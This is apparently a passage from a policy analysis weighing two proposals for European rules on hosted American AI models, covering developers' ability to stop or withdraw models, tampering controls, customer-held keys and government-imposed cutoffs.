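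Under Barczentewicz's plan, most European customers would keep using American models over a network, so the developer could stop, update and monitor them as it does now. His rules for sensitive services would be stricter. He would drop the draft law's ownership tests but keep its controls against remote tampering, and apply them to every provider, foreign or European. Mistral might then have to give up a nightly licence check that the Commission's draft would forbid only for foreign suppliers. He also wants only customers to hold the keys to their data, and sensitive AI work to run in sealed processing, which would make it much harder for developers to spot misuse.

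His suggestion of keeping American weights on European soil would change little unless European governments also negotiated over who controls the decryption key.

Chavez's approach would preserve the most safety control, because it limits the government and leaves the developer's tools alone. Anthropic could still withdraw a dangerous version from every hosted customer in an afternoon. His rule that essential services should keep running through a cutoff is the weak point, because a hospital needs a dangerous model to stop. The rule would work better if it protected the service rather than the model, by requiring the supplier to keep an older version available, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

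His requirement that officials name the law behind each cutoff would take little effort and help whichever approach Europe chose. When a model stops, its operator needs to know whether to leave it off because the developer has found a flaw, or look for another way to run it because a government has imposed a sanction.
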